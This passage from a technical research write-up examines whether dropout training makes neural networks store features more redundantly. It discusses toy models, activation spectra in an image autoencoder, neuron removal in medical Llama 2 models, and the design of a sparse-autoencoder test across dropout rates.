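This threshold is 0.95 at r = 0.1 and 0.75 at r = 0.4. Above it, the layer stores only the sum of the features, so the decoder can't separate them and both outputs always have the same value.

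Counting features by their norms would miss this loss, because at r = 0.4 each of the two features still has a squared length of 0.375. They now point in the same direction, so their overlap has increased. With correlated features, dropout can therefore leave a layer with fewer distinguishable features and more overlap, whereas in Pona's sparse models the number of features and the overlap both fell.

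Features that never occur together can have the opposite arrangement. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two groups of 100 features, with only one group active at a time. Some features from different groups had very large negative overlaps, which cause no harm if the features are never active together. It is unknown how dropout would affect such pairs in a wide layer. Adding dropout to Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder would be a good next step, since the features are known and their correlations come from real text.

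### Activation spectra in an image autoencoder

Marshall and Kirchner studied dropout in an autoencoder for small photographs, a much larger network than the toy models. They built its encoder from a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify images, and trained the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. They varied the dropout rate across the layers, with examples at 0%, 40% and 80%.

For each layer, Marshall and Kirchner measured the variance of the activations along each principal component, ordered from largest to smallest. They fitted a power law to this activation spectrum, with the variance of component k proportional to k^α. A more negative α means that the variance falls faster and the activity lies mostly in a few directions. Many neurons then carry overlapping information, which is what Marshall and Kirchner mean when they call the code redundant.

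Higher dropout rates generally gave a more negative α, though α was still close to −1 at 20% dropout. In the middle and late layers, the spectra also developed a step, with a group of large components followed by a steep drop. Marshall and Kirchner consider this a sign of error correction, since an ideal linear error-correcting code would have a sharp step. Random projections of the activations also explained more of the variance in the input images when the dropout rate was higher, which is further evidence of redundancy.

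We can't count a layer's features from its spectrum. The spectrum of a layer with m neurons has at most m components, however many features the layer stores. In a two-neuron toy model with independent, equally variable features, five features arranged as a pentagon produce the same variance in every direction, and so do two features at right angles. The two spectra are therefore identical after scaling. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* makes a similar point about effective rank and the participation ratio, two common summaries of a spectrum.

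A spectrum can also become steeper without any loss of features. The linear autoencoder in the earlier example has five neurons and features at strengths of 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24. Without dropout, the weakest direction has 24% as much variance as the strongest. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the best network subtracts about 0.22 from every strength, leaving 0.78 for the strongest and 0.02 for the weakest. The ratio falls to about 2%, but the network still stores all five features.

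The fitted exponents also call for some caution. The fit uses only components 10 to 50, and a spectrum with a step doesn't follow a power law, so α depends on whether the step falls within that range. Marshall and Kirchner also didn't match the networks for reconstruction error. At 80% dropout, an autoencoder may keep only the coarse structure of an image, which would make the spectrum steeper even if the network had learned no error correction.

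They also measured GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and found that α stayed above −1 in every layer, so the variance fell more slowly than in the dropout-trained image networks. They had no GPT-2 XL trained without dropout for comparison. The difference from the image networks could come from the lower dropout rate, the architecture, or language itself.

### Removing neurons after training

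Marshall and Kirchner's argument inspired a way to detect questions outside a language model's specialty. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) assumed that a specialised model stores familiar material more redundantly, so more neurons should have to be switched off before its answers to familiar questions change. They tested two medical models built on Llama 2, one for eye diseases and one for mental health. For each question, they switched off more and more of the most active neurons in a layer until GPT-4o classified the answer as changed. They repeated this for three layers and combined the results. The method detected unfamiliar questions better than three simpler versions did.

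Gupta and colleagues applied dropout only to finished models and didn't compare models trained at different dropout rates, so their experiment doesn't test what dropout does during training. An answer can also survive dropout because the model scores it far above the alternatives, whether or not the model stores anything redundantly.

Switching off the most active neurons is also much harsher than ordinary dropout. If activation sizes follow an exponential distribution, the top 1% of neurons account for about 16% of the layer's total squared activation, whereas a random 1% account for about 1% on average. A code that withstands random losses might still fail quickly when the most active neurons are switched off.

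Liu and colleagues compared BERT models trained with and without dropout by trying to change facts stored in them with two editing methods. MEND, which changes the weights, worked better on the model trained without dropout, given enough pretraining. ReFT, which changes the activations, worked about equally well on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some. But they didn't look for the copies directly, and the model without dropout was also better at its original task, which could have made it easier to edit.

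### Designing a decisive test

The sparse-parity networks seem to be the only ones that researchers have trained at several dropout rates and then examined with sparse autoencoders. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for language models. Starting with the pretrained models that Liu and colleagues released would take little compute, but a decisive test would need new models with closely matched performance.

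Pona stopped a clean model early to match performance, but early stopping can bias the result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy models with 20 features and 20 neurons, which can represent every feature without superposition. In the first set of runs, insufficient training made about 8% of features appear to be in superposition at 95% sparsity, and 82% at 99%. Some of the extra superposition in Pona's early-stopped model could have come from the same problem, which makes that control less conclusive.

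The narrower, fully trained clean model suggested earlier for Pona's experiment would avoid this problem, provided that its loss matched the dropout model's. The full set of comparisons would be:

| Model to compare with the dropout model | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Clean, same width, fully trained | The total effect of dropout, including worse performance |
| Clean, same width, stopped at equal loss | Whether worse performance explains the difference |
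| Clean, narrower, fully trained to equal loss | Whether dropout does more than make the layer effectively narrower |
| Gaussian noise, same width, equal loss | Whether removing whole neurons matters |

Researchers should measure every loss with the noise turned off, and repeat the comparisons at several widths and at dropout rates such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They should also test dropout on the MLP neurons separately from dropout on the layer outputs, since only dropout on the neurons closely resembles the toy experiments.

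Testing low dropout rates would take many training runs. The wide-layer estimate suggests that the number of features would differ by only about 10% at r = 0.1. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about six models per rate if the standard deviation of the count across random seeds is 5%, and about 17 if it is 10%. Starting at r = 0.3 would be more practical, though few language models have used a rate that high.

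Counting the features is the hardest part, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which sparse autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) warns that an autoencoder learns incorrect features if the wrong number of its components are active at a time.

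The best autoencoder settings may differ between a model trained with dropout and one trained without it, so using the same settings for both could create a false difference. Besides scaling the activations, researchers should train autoencoders with a range of sizes and sparsity settings and check whether the dropout model has fewer features across all of them. They should first check that this procedure recovers the known number of features in toy models trained with dropout, including models with correlated features.

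The test also needs a separate measure of redundancy. Researchers could use the probes proposed for the parity networks, and could remove the contributions of single layers to see whether other layers compensate. The clean models need the same tests, because self-repair occurs without dropout. The results would support the idea that redundant storage crowds out features only if the dropout-trained network had more redundancy and fewer features than both equal-loss clean models. If only redundancy rose, the network might be using several layers for the extra protection.
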